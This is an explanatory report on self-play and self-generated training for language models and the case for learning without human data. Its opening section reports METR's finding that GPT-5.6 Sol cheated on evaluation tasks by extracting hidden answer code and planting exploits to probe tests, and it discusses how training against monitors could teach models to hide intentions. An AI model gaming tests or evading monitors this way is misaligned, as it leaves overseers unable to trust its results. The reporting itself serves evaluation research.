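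METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

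| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it did not do. Excluding the attempts where it cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems.

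These results come from an evaluation, so they do not show which part of training, if any, led to the cheating. METR also notes that instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

Developers could try to train the behaviour away by penalising every attempt a monitor flags, but the monitor then becomes part of the reward. The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore considers it a good sign that OpenAI did not train against the model's written reasoning, since doing so could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR also warns that further training could make models better at evading monitoring, and that outside testers cannot rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

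## Language models that set their own problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on questions and answers supplied by people, and AlphaProof trained on statements derived from problems supplied by people. Several groups have tried to remove this dependence on people by having a language model write the problems as well as solve them. The proposer and the solver usually start from the same pretrained model.

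### How the loop works

A round of training has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. **Filter.** The system discards problems that are malformed or otherwise unusable.
3. **Attempt.** The solver tries each remaining problem several times.
4. **Check.** A program, or a vote among the solver's own answers, decides which attempts count as correct.
5. **Update.** Reinforcement learning makes the solver's correct answers more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write problems of a useful difficulty.

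Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model play both roles and used Python for the filtering and checking. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives. Suppose the program adds the last two numbers in a list, so the input [3, 1, 4] gives 5. The solver may face three kinds of question about it:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input, and must predict the output.
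- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output, and must find an input that produces it. The list [2, 3] is as good an answer as the original, because Python runs the program on it and gets 5.
- **Induction.** The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program. Python then tests its program on further examples.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python computes the output, so the answer is right even if the model could not have worked it out. The filter rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use packages that could harm the computer or give different outputs on two runs. To keep the tasks varied, the proposer's prompt includes a few earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a function that returns its input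 unchanged.

Most mathematics problems in ordinary language do not come with a program that computes the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a vote among a model's own answers instead. It trains two copies of a model, first the proposer while the solver stays fixed, and then the solver while the proposer stays fixed. Between these stages, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct and keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it. The proposer loses reward for questions worded like many others in the same batch.

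### Two ways to reward the proposer

In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate (the share of attempts that are correct), except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. In R-Zero, the reward before the penalty for repetition is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. If s and p are both 2/8, the reward is 0.75 in Absolute Zero and 0.5 in R-Zero.

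The solve rate s measures how often the solver is correct, while p measures only how consistent its answers are. The table shows both rewards for eight attempts at a problem whose correct answer is 12.

| The solver's eight answers | s | Absolute Zero's reward | p | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 four times, four different wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
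| 12 twice, six different wrong answers | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 12 twice, 10 six times | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 every time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the solver answers 10 six times and 12 twice, R-Zero takes 10 as the correct answer, even if it is wrong. If the solver gave that wrong answer seven times in ten, the question would pass the filter and training would reinforce the mistake. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, makes the related objection that R-Zero's reward measures how confused the solver is, but not whether a problem would teach it anything about using tools, which was that project's goal.

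The formulas also favour different levels of difficulty. Huang and colleagues aim for p = 1/2 because a right-or-wrong reward varies most when both results are equally likely, and this variation sets a minimum for how much the solver could still learn. Absolute Zero favours harder tasks. If the solver makes eight attempts and succeeds on each with probability q, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, which is highest at about q = 0.26. A task with q = 0.01 has an expected reward of only 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail. Without the rule that gives zero reward when every attempt fails, the proposer would get the highest reward by writing impossible tasks, like the maze designer that walls off the goal.

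### Results on code and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a pretrained coding model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems that people had collected, scored 48.6.

However, that model had started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from the same version, it reached 46.8, so Absolute Zero's lead depended on the starting model. In mathematics alone, a coder model trained on 484,000 collected examples scored 45.8, compared with 39.1 for the Absolute Zero coder. That training had also lowered the coder model's coding score from 56.6 to 37.2, whereas Absolute Zero raised scores in both subjects.

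Most of Absolute Zero's improvement was in mathematics, although it was trained only on code. The coder model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points and its coding average by 5.0. Models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Its average on three general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.3 to 31.2, although the abstract gives the gain as 7.54 points. Huang and colleagues also trained the model on a standard set of human-written mathematics problems with known answers. Its mathematics average was then 50.6, so the self-written problems were nearly as useful as the human-written ones.

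Absolute Zero, run on the same starting model, scored 46.4 in mathematics. This comparison favours R-Zero because its proposer is instructed to write competition mathematics problems, while Absolute Zero's proposer writes programs.

The two studies differ on how much training the proposer appears to help. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver gave 45.4, compared with 46.8 for training both roles and 39.8 for the untrained model, so most of the gain came without training the proposer. In R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model, a solver that practised on questions from an untrained proposer reached only 45.0, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on training the proposer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share was about one-third.

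### Learning to reason from simple games

A game can supply unlimited problems without a model to propose them. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game with a winner and a loser. One model plays both sides. On each turn it writes its reasoning and then its move, and at the end each side receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

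SPIRAL uses REINFORCE but compares each result with the average for that game and side. If the player who moves first averages 0.4 and the second player averages −0.4, a win, which scores 1, counts as 0.6 above average for the first player and 1.4 for the second. This keeps training from crediting a move for the advantage of going first. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning benchmarks fell.

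With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, none of which involved the games. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score to only 39.7. Training on the poker game alone raised it to 43.4, so one game was enough for most of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model against opponents that did not improve. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores levelled off earlier than with self-play. They concluded that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's patterns of play. Against random opponents, its benchmark scores did not improve. This was a useful check because earlier research suggested that even random rewards sometimes raise a model's scores by bringing out behaviour it already has.

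To find out what reasoning carried over from games to mathematics, the team had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The shared patterns are consistent with reasoning learned in games helping with mathematics, but do not prove it, since training could have strengthened reasoning in each independently.

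The table summarises the three projects. Their benchmarks differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| System and starting model | Practice material | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Code puzzles it writes | 40.2 | 50.4 | 48.6 from human mathematics problems, with a different starting model |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics problems it writes | 42.6 | 49.9 | 45.0 with an untrained proposer |
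| SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base | Three games | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 from imitating a larger model's games |

### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both claim to use zero data, but the claim covers only the training done after pretraining. The Qwen and Llama models they started from had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. R-Zero prompts its proposer to act as "an expert competition-math problem setter" and to avoid famous contest problems. The model can follow these instructions only because it has read about mathematics competitions. People also chose the kinds of task, wrote the filters and, for Absolute Zero, supplied the Python interpreter.

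The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a coder model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from human mathematics problems. It also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying. SPIRAL helped much less when a model had already learned to reason, raising DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 60.4 to 61.8.

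These patterns suggest that self-play partly brings out abilities acquired in pretraining, although a model that already scores well also has less room to improve. The main results measure accuracy on a single attempt or averaged over attempts, so they don't show whether the starting model could already solve the same problems given enough tries, the question Yue and colleagues raised with pass@k.

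### Why the loop can collapse

A program that trains on its own problems can also get worse. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then fell below its first-round score in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round.

One likely cause is that the official answers became less reliable. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. The questions had become harder, since the first-round solver got 59% of the first set right and 47% of the third. Over the same rounds, the share of official answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. A separate check with Gemini gave lower figures, 71% in the first round and 42% in the fourth.

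Wrong answers do not fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its official answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% of its answers were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written material also reduces variety and strengthens a model's existing biases. When a single model played both roles in another experiment, its official answers were less accurate from the start and its performance peaked after one round.

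In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the filter, which determines which problems enter the training data, from the reward, which determines what the models learn from them. Earlier work had often combined the two. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written. The strict filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without it, any program in a readable format could enter.

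They also varied the rewards. The solver was rewarded either for giving the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. Under the agreement reward, if four of its 16 answers were the same, each of those four earned 4/16, whether or not it was correct. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

The team repeated the experiment in a small artificial language to separate the effects of the loop from quirks of Python. Each expression that runs in it gives exactly one whole number.

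| Filter | Answer used to score the proposer | Solver earns reward for | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | Truth | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | Truth | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Truth | 0.6% | 58% |
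| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Every combination learned with the filter on, even when neither role was scored against the truth, but every combination collapsed in Python when the filter was off. A solver that earns reward for agreement can get the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Once all 16 answers match, their advantages under GRPO are all zero, so training no longer pushes the solver to change and the collapse is irreversible. In Python, the gap between the agreement reward and accuracy almost reached its maximum within about 200 steps.

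A solver rewarded for predicting the true output fails for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer writes programs whose output changes between runs or depends on how Python displays a number, so the "true" output becomes a poor guide to whether the solver understood the program. Such programs cannot be written in the small language, where solvers trained on the true output stayed near their starting accuracy even without the filter. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore applies to environments that allow ambiguous problems.

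They also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox", in which a proposer with access to the truth can make collapse faster when the solver is rewarded for agreement. They attribute this to the proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver can most easily settle on a shared answer. The evidence is limited to a difference in speed between two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, the solver trained with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 38% compared with 18%. The explanation must also account for the filtered runs, in which the programs were clean and the same agreement reward did no harm.

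Letting even 5% of the invalid programs through the filter raised the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on training problems from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems hardly changed. It was still 65% when 20% of the invalid programs got through, but fell to 0.4% when 40% did. Scores on a broader set of tests still looked normal at that point, so average benchmark scores can hide a collapse in the skill being trained.

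A strict filter keeps training stable but does not ensure continued progress. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training data, and progress stopped once the solver had nothing left to learn from the older ones. Loosening the filter did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

Their filter also needs a program that checks whether a problem is valid. Absolute Zero uses Python for this, but R-Zero has no such program. It discards questions on which the solver's answers agree too little or too much, so an ill-posed question can pass if the level of agreement falls within the accepted range.

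### Attempts to make it more stable

The most direct remedy is to add some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds it to a version of R-Zero's loop. It trains the proposer for five steps and then the solver for ten, because a single update changes the solver's ability very little. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time it gets new questions, which suggests that the proposer keeps making them harder.

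Huang and colleagues' own experiments support using human data too. Training on a mixture of human and self-written problems gave an average mathematics score of 51.0, slightly better than training on either source alone. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human problems worked better still, scoring 2.35 points higher than training on the human problems alone.

Outside documents can provide information that is new to both the proposer and the solver, without human-written questions. SPICE, a self-play system from 2025, uses a collection of documents as its environment. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives both roles a search tool. Its proposer writes questions that take different numbers of searches to answer, and receives less reward for easy ones as the solver improves. Documents can also provide something to check answers against, but the proposer can still misread them or write an ambiguous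 question.

Other projects change how the work is judged. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that develops along with the proposer and solver. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended generation, where answers can't be checked exactly. A learned judge could make self-play useful for tasks such as writing, but it would be open to reward hacking. Pu and colleagues describe Self-Guided Self-Play, in which a third role scores problems for relevance.

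A better proposer reward might also help. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several versions of the solver. If each version answers a question consistently but their answers differ, at least one has something to learn. If every version answers inconsistently, the question may be unclear. However, versions trained on the same data can share a mistake, which the disagreement reward cannot detect.

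These methods all either add information that the solver's own vote lacks or use the vote more carefully. Pu and colleagues' results suggest focusing first on what enters the training data, at least where a program can check it.

### Pretraining without natural data

Researchers have also applied self-play to formal mathematics, code repair and tool use, but nearly always with pretrained models. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started both roles from random parameters and trained neither on natural data.

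Their *generator* takes the place of the proposer. It writes short programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. The language can express any computation, given enough time and memory, and every program the generator writes will run. Each program produces a sequence of bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. One early program sets a number to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. A second network, the *learner*, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, as a language model predicts text.

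The generator needs a reward for useful sequences. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that are hard to predict, but random bytes are always hard to predict and teach the learner nothing. Instead, their reward is high when training on a new sequence would change the learner's parameters by a large amount, along the same line as they have moved over roughly the second half of training so far.

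Suppose the learner has two parameters, which have recently changed by (3, 0). A sequence that would change them by (2, 0) has a reward of 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6. A sequence the learner has nearly mastered might change them by (0.1, 0), for a reward of 0.3. A random sequence that would change them by (0, 2) has a reward of 0. The full formula also rescales each parameter in the same way as the training algorithm and takes the absolute value of the result.

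This reward led the generator to more structured programs. Within 512 rounds, it had produced quadratic and cubic sequences and the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these sequences among 164 million randomly chosen programs.

They then tested how well the learner predicted natural data that it had never trained on, including text, images, speech, music and DNA. The prediction error fell with computing power C approximately as

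L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where E is the error that remains however much computing power the method uses. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the error above E. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099.

This does not mean that self-play predicts text better than ordinary pretraining. The exponent α describes how quickly the error approaches its floor, and self-play has a higher floor because running abstract programs cannot teach the learner facts about the world, such as the capital of France or the meaning of an English word. The learner can acquire only general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, that also appear in natural data.

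The self-play learner learned some of these patterns. After seeing enough examples in its input, it could reverse a string or recall which items belonged together almost perfectly, without further training. Learners trained on randomly chosen programs could not do this and improved much more slowly on natural data. Learners trained on sequences from artificial grammars, which draw on a designer's knowledge of grammar, predicted text and code better than the self-play learner but predicted images, music and speech worse.

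The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than 1% the size of Qwen3-4B, and read at most 4,096 bytes at a time. Neither network trained on web text or DNA, but the team used prediction error on both to choose settings such as the learning rate. Cowsik and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and do not expect it to replace natural data.

A more practical use may be to provide the starting parameters for ordinary pretraining. A self-play learner with 24.4 million parameters finished training on a set of images after 421 million tokens, compared with 588 million when starting from random parameters. For audio, it took 320 million tokens instead of 496 million. The difference in prediction error had narrowed considerably by the end, and these figures exclude the computing power used for self-play. Cowsik and colleagues argue that this computation can be shared across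 types of data, since one self-play model served as the starting point for text, images and audio.

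## Whether learning without human data is a good research bet

Most language models that write their own problems have already learned from an enormous amount of human text. A few researchers want to train models without that text, just as AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. This research may fail, or it may succeed only after methods that need fewer resources have reached the same goal.

### The case for learning from experience

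*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for relying less on human data. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will, and that progress from imitating people is "demonstrably slowing". An agent that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data, which become more advanced as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, which by their count started with about 100,000 proofs created by people and then generated 100 million more.

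Silver and Sutton also argue that human data limit what a system can learn, since no dataset contains a theorem nobody has discovered. A system trained to satisfy expert raters has a similar limit, because it gets no reward for a good idea that the raters fail to appreciate. As an example, they say a system trained on human reasoning 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect agents will have to do the same.

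Silver and Sutton propose agents that would learn continuously for months or years, whereas a chatbot typically handles one short conversation at a time. The agents would act through software, instruments and robots, get their rewards from measured results, and plan with a learned model of how the world responds. They might also reason in something other than human language, which Silver and Sutton doubt is the most efficient medium for thought.

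The claim about a slowdown is the weakest part of this case because the essay cites no measurement for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has since published figures on how its pretraining has improved over time, measured by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. Larger networks and better methods can also lower perplexity, so the improvement does not show that good text is still plentiful.

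The argument about limits is stronger, but it applies only to systems that do nothing but imitate. AlphaGo began with human games and still found move 37. AlphaProof trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text before it proved anything, so it added experience to human data. Silver and Sutton themselves claim that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence in many important areas. They add in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns only from experience, but that experience includes people. Their essay gives good reasons to add much more experience to training, but it does not show that an agent learns better by starting with no human data.

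### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's new company is making that stronger bet. He left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company formed in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, one of its investors, say the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs. They say its method uses no pre-training or imitation.

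The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes agents that use world models to predict the consequences of their actions and keep adapting after release. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* lists robotics and electricity grids among the intended applications. It also reports an interview in which Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one.

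Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round. In June, it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Four of the six people it later named as cofounders came from DeepMind, and three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

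AlphaStar also gives reason to doubt the plan. In its developers' simplified tests, an agent trained without human replays was weaker than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II. Ineffable's researchers therefore know the difficulty first hand, but as of late November 2026 the company does not appear to have published a technical result, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether it has a better method.

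The funding is poor evidence that the method will work. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* calls the investment "the ultimate people bet", which suggests that Silver's record counted for more than any particular result. Investors also do not need to think success is likely. If the company would be worth $500 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, a buyer at a $5 billion valuation breaks even on average with a 1% chance of success, ignoring later share issues and the years of waiting.

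### How much one game can teach

A common objection is that reinforcement learning gets too little information from each attempt. A win-or-loss result carries at most one bit, and less if the two results weren't equally likely. During pretraining, a language model instead receives a correct answer at every token. If it chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, each answer carries up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, drew this contrast in a 2016 lecture by comparing intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the bulk of it and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top.

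The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games carried at most 4.9 million bits. At 16.6 bits per token, about 295,000 tokens of text, or two or three novels, could carry as much. The text used to pretrain AlphaProof could carry about a million times as much.

However, AlphaGo Zero learned from its search as well as from game results. The search supplied a target for every move, which makes 735 million targets at 150 moves per game. Naming one of 362 possible moves takes up to log₂ 362, or about 8.5 bits, so the search could supply more than a thousand times as many bits as the results did.

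| Source of targets | Number of targets | Most bits per target | Most bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's results | 4.9 million | 1 | 4.9 million |
| The move its search preferred | 735 million | 8.5 | 6.2 billion |
| AlphaProof's pretraining text | 300 billion | 16.6 | 5 trillion |

Including the search reduces the text's advantage from a factor of a million to about 800. The true gap between these limits is even smaller, because the search's full set of move probabilities can carry more information than its preferred move alone.

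Training rarely gets close to any of these limits, because a learner gains little from a target it could already predict. In the earlier example of a search, the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search changed them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The network can reduce its average error on this target by only

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.03 bits.

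At that rate, 735 million positions would supply about 25 million bits, only five times as many as the results. Text is often predictable too. A token that the model predicted with 90% probability carries just 0.15 bits.

The search targets also differ from text because AlphaGo Zero calculates them from the rules and its own network. In principle, a person who knows arithmetic learns nothing new by working out that 17 × 23 is 391, but remembering the answer saves effort later. Similarly, search gives the network conclusions it could not reach in a single pass.

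Language models usually train without this kind of search, so the objection is stronger for them. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a question that it answers correctly a quarter of the time. Finding out whether the answer was right provides about 0.8 bits of information, and the training method spreads that one result over all 10,000 tokens. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. Getting so little information from each answer is a reason to do most of the learning before reinforcement learning begins.

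An agent that starts from scratch can learn from its observations as well as its rewards. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and a world model can train on all of them at every step. Silver and Sutton's proposal includes such a model, so the one-bit limit does not rule the proposal out. But most of those numbers may describe scenery that is irrelevant to what the agent should do. An advantage of text is that people chose what to write down, often after difficult trials. The sentence "this mushroom is poisonous" contains very few bits, but it can keep a reader from being poisoned.

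### Trials, simulators and transfer

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days. If each attempt at a physical task took a day, a laboratory with 1,000 robots would need more than 13 years to make as many attempts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials, such as those of a new drug, take time. They mention this as something that might slow AI's self-improvement, but the same delay is a disadvantage for a company trying to train an agent.

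Better methods can reduce the number of trials, as EfficientZero did in Atari games and DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. But each of these agents learned a single game, whereas a superlearner would have to learn everything from motor skills to science. It would also have to learn without instructions in any human language, at least until it had learned one.

A good simulator avoids the wait. Engineers can calculate how an electricity grid will respond to a failed power line, which may explain why Ineffable is interested in grids. No simulator can predict as reliably how a jury will react to an argument or whether customers will like a new product. A developer could train a model to predict people's reactions from records of their behaviour, but this would reintroduce human data.

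Silver and Sutton accept that earlier reinforcement learning did not overcome this problem. They write that its agents succeeded in Go, poker, StarCraft II and other domains but "did not leap the gap" from simulation to open-ended problems. They propose letting agents act in the real world through computers and instruments. Software tools already make many kinds of trial easy to repeat, so an agent can, for example, run a program thousands of times a day. This helps much less with tasks whose results take months to arrive.

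Skills learned from scratch have also not carried over well between environments. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each board game. Practice at hide-and-seek gave OpenAI's agents an advantage on only three of five new tasks in the same simulator. If every new environment needs its own long training run, an agent trained this way would cost far more to use than a language model that can attempt a new task from a written description.

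Silver and Sutton point to the hypothesis that a single reward, pursued well enough in a complex environment, could produce broad intelligence. An agent that has to earn money in a city, for instance, might need to learn language, navigation and bargaining. The hypothesis plausibly describes what a very capable agent would have to learn, but it does not explain how a beginner would learn these things. Even a task with 20 correct steps can take an agent acting at random 10²⁰ attempts.

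### Starting from a pretrained model

The intermediate position is to start with human data and then improve the model through reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Patel in 2024 that he saw no theoretical reason why an AlphaZero-like system could not learn everything from scratch. However, he thought the quickest and most plausible route to general intelligence was to use existing human knowledge and add AlphaZero-style planning on top. Karpathy's view is similar. He described pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution, which gives animals considerable built-in ability before they start to learn.

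Pretraining reduces several of the difficulties of starting from scratch. It gives the model a reasonable first guess at each step, so reinforcement learning has some successes to build on. It also gives the model a language in which people can set it tasks. SIMA 2's underlying model, for example, could do very little in the training games until it had learned from recordings of people playing.

Silver objects that a human starting point may also hold the model back. Experiments by Yue and colleagues give this some support, because the reinforcement learning they tested mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce. A model that learns from scratch inherits no bad habits from human data, but it starts with no successes to reinforce. Which approach is better depends on whether removing those habits takes less training than learning everything else from scratch.

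Researchers who doubt that language models are enough do not necessarily want to give up human data. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, sees continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces, but a pretrained model could learn continuously too. The same article mentions a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a DeepMind researcher who believes that language models still have a lot of potential. LeCun called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). But he does not support the superlearner plan, since his cake comparison gives reinforcement learning a small part.

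Some research that starts from scratch may still be worth funding, even for someone who expects the intermediate position to prove correct. Most large laboratories already work on pretrained models, so one more group may add less there than it would on a neglected approach. Tworek, who has left OpenAI, says heavily commercial companies like it can no longer do such fundamental research. Methods developed without human data may also be useful with it. AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's search and training loop with a pretrained network, the kind of benefit Hassabis expected from this research.

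### What the discoveries of 2026 add

Critics of language models have often claimed that a system trained on human text cannot discover anything new. This was hard to test while the models mostly solved problems whose answers people already knew. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said that the results without them could contain errors, so the manuscripts cannot all be counted as established discoveries.

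A more firmly checked result followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that the proof was correct. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Mowshowitz reports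 that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

The checks show that the theorem is true, but not how much the model contributed. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge said he had steered the research towards a promising approach. In a note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics when he published. Even if his guidance was essential, it is hard to argue that Claude only repeated what people had already written.

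OpenAI has also announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists affirmed the Lean version, but OpenAI had appointed those physicists and had not released the 1,147-page written proof. This confirmation was weaker than that of the Riemann proof, which people and programs outside Anthropic confirmed.

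Mathematics has an exact verifier, so these results are weak evidence about discovery where no program can check the answer. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games by acting. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5% or less. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

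That score comes from the standard harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The difference therefore comes from the harness, not from further learning by the model. Either score shows that a pretrained model can learn a good deal by interacting with an unfamiliar game. But the games are small and their designers already knew the rules, so a model that scores well has not discovered anything new to people, as it would by proving a new theorem.

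These results show that a model that starts from human text can still make new discoveries. They are compatible with Silver and Sutton's criticism, which was of systems that rely on human data alone. Supporters of learning from experience can cite the mathematics as evidence for their view, because a proof checker lets a model learn from its own attempts. Alpöge did not identify the version of Claude in his announcement, so outsiders cannot trace the proof to a particular part of its training.

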